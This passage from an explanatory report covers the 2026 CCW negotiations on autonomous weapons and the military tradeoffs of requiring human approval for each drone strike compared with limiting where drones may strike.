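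According to a United Nations transcript, the chair also distinguished weapons that choose what to attack within a class of targets from weapons sent against a particular formation that the attackers have identified. The first kind clearly falls within the definition, but the second may not. Drones sent after the scattered tanks in Just Security's example could therefore be hard to classify.

On November 21, the CCW's 128 parties agreed to spend the next two years on an international instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties agreed to "elaborate" the instrument instead. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the final text also lost a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Løvold criticizes the outcome, but the ICRC (2026)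 also regretted that the conference had not clearly and immediately authorized negotiations on binding rules.

The parties have not decided whether the instrument will be binding, or which weapons it will ban and which it will only regulate. They also set no limits on targets, time or area. The process requires consensus, so any party can block a decision.

### The military cost of tight limits

According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for further restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own forms of human control. He also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Turkey said for the record that it did not interpret the September text as requiring constant direct human control.

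These positions suit governments that want to keep their weapons, but they also have a serious military argument behind them. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the links of 80. If every strike needs approval, only 20 drones can attack, and if 80 percent of them succeed, they destroy 16 targets. If the other 80 may attack without approval, and 60 percent of them hit the right target and 5 percent the wrong one, they destroy 48 more targets and make four wrong strikes. An army that gives up three-quarters of its successful strikes may lose the battle, which would harm its own soldiers and civilians.

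Whether the four wrong strikes are acceptable depends on where they land, since they may hit wrecks and decoys on an evacuated front line but buses in a town. This makes limiting where drones can strike more attractive than requiring approval for every strike, because drones can keep operating without a communications link where few civilians are at risk. The earlier calculation about jammed vetoes leads to a similar conclusion.

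But limits on place can also exclude the intended target. Tanks moving at 30 kilometers per hour can be 10 kilometers away 20 minutes after a reconnaissance aircraft last saw them. To be sure of covering them, a commander would have to let the drones search a circle of about 314 square kilometers, nearly 80 times the area of the small box in the example above. She can shrink the circle by getting a fresher sighting or launching from closer to the front. If she can do neither, she has to choose between letting the tanks go and accepting many more chances to hit something else.
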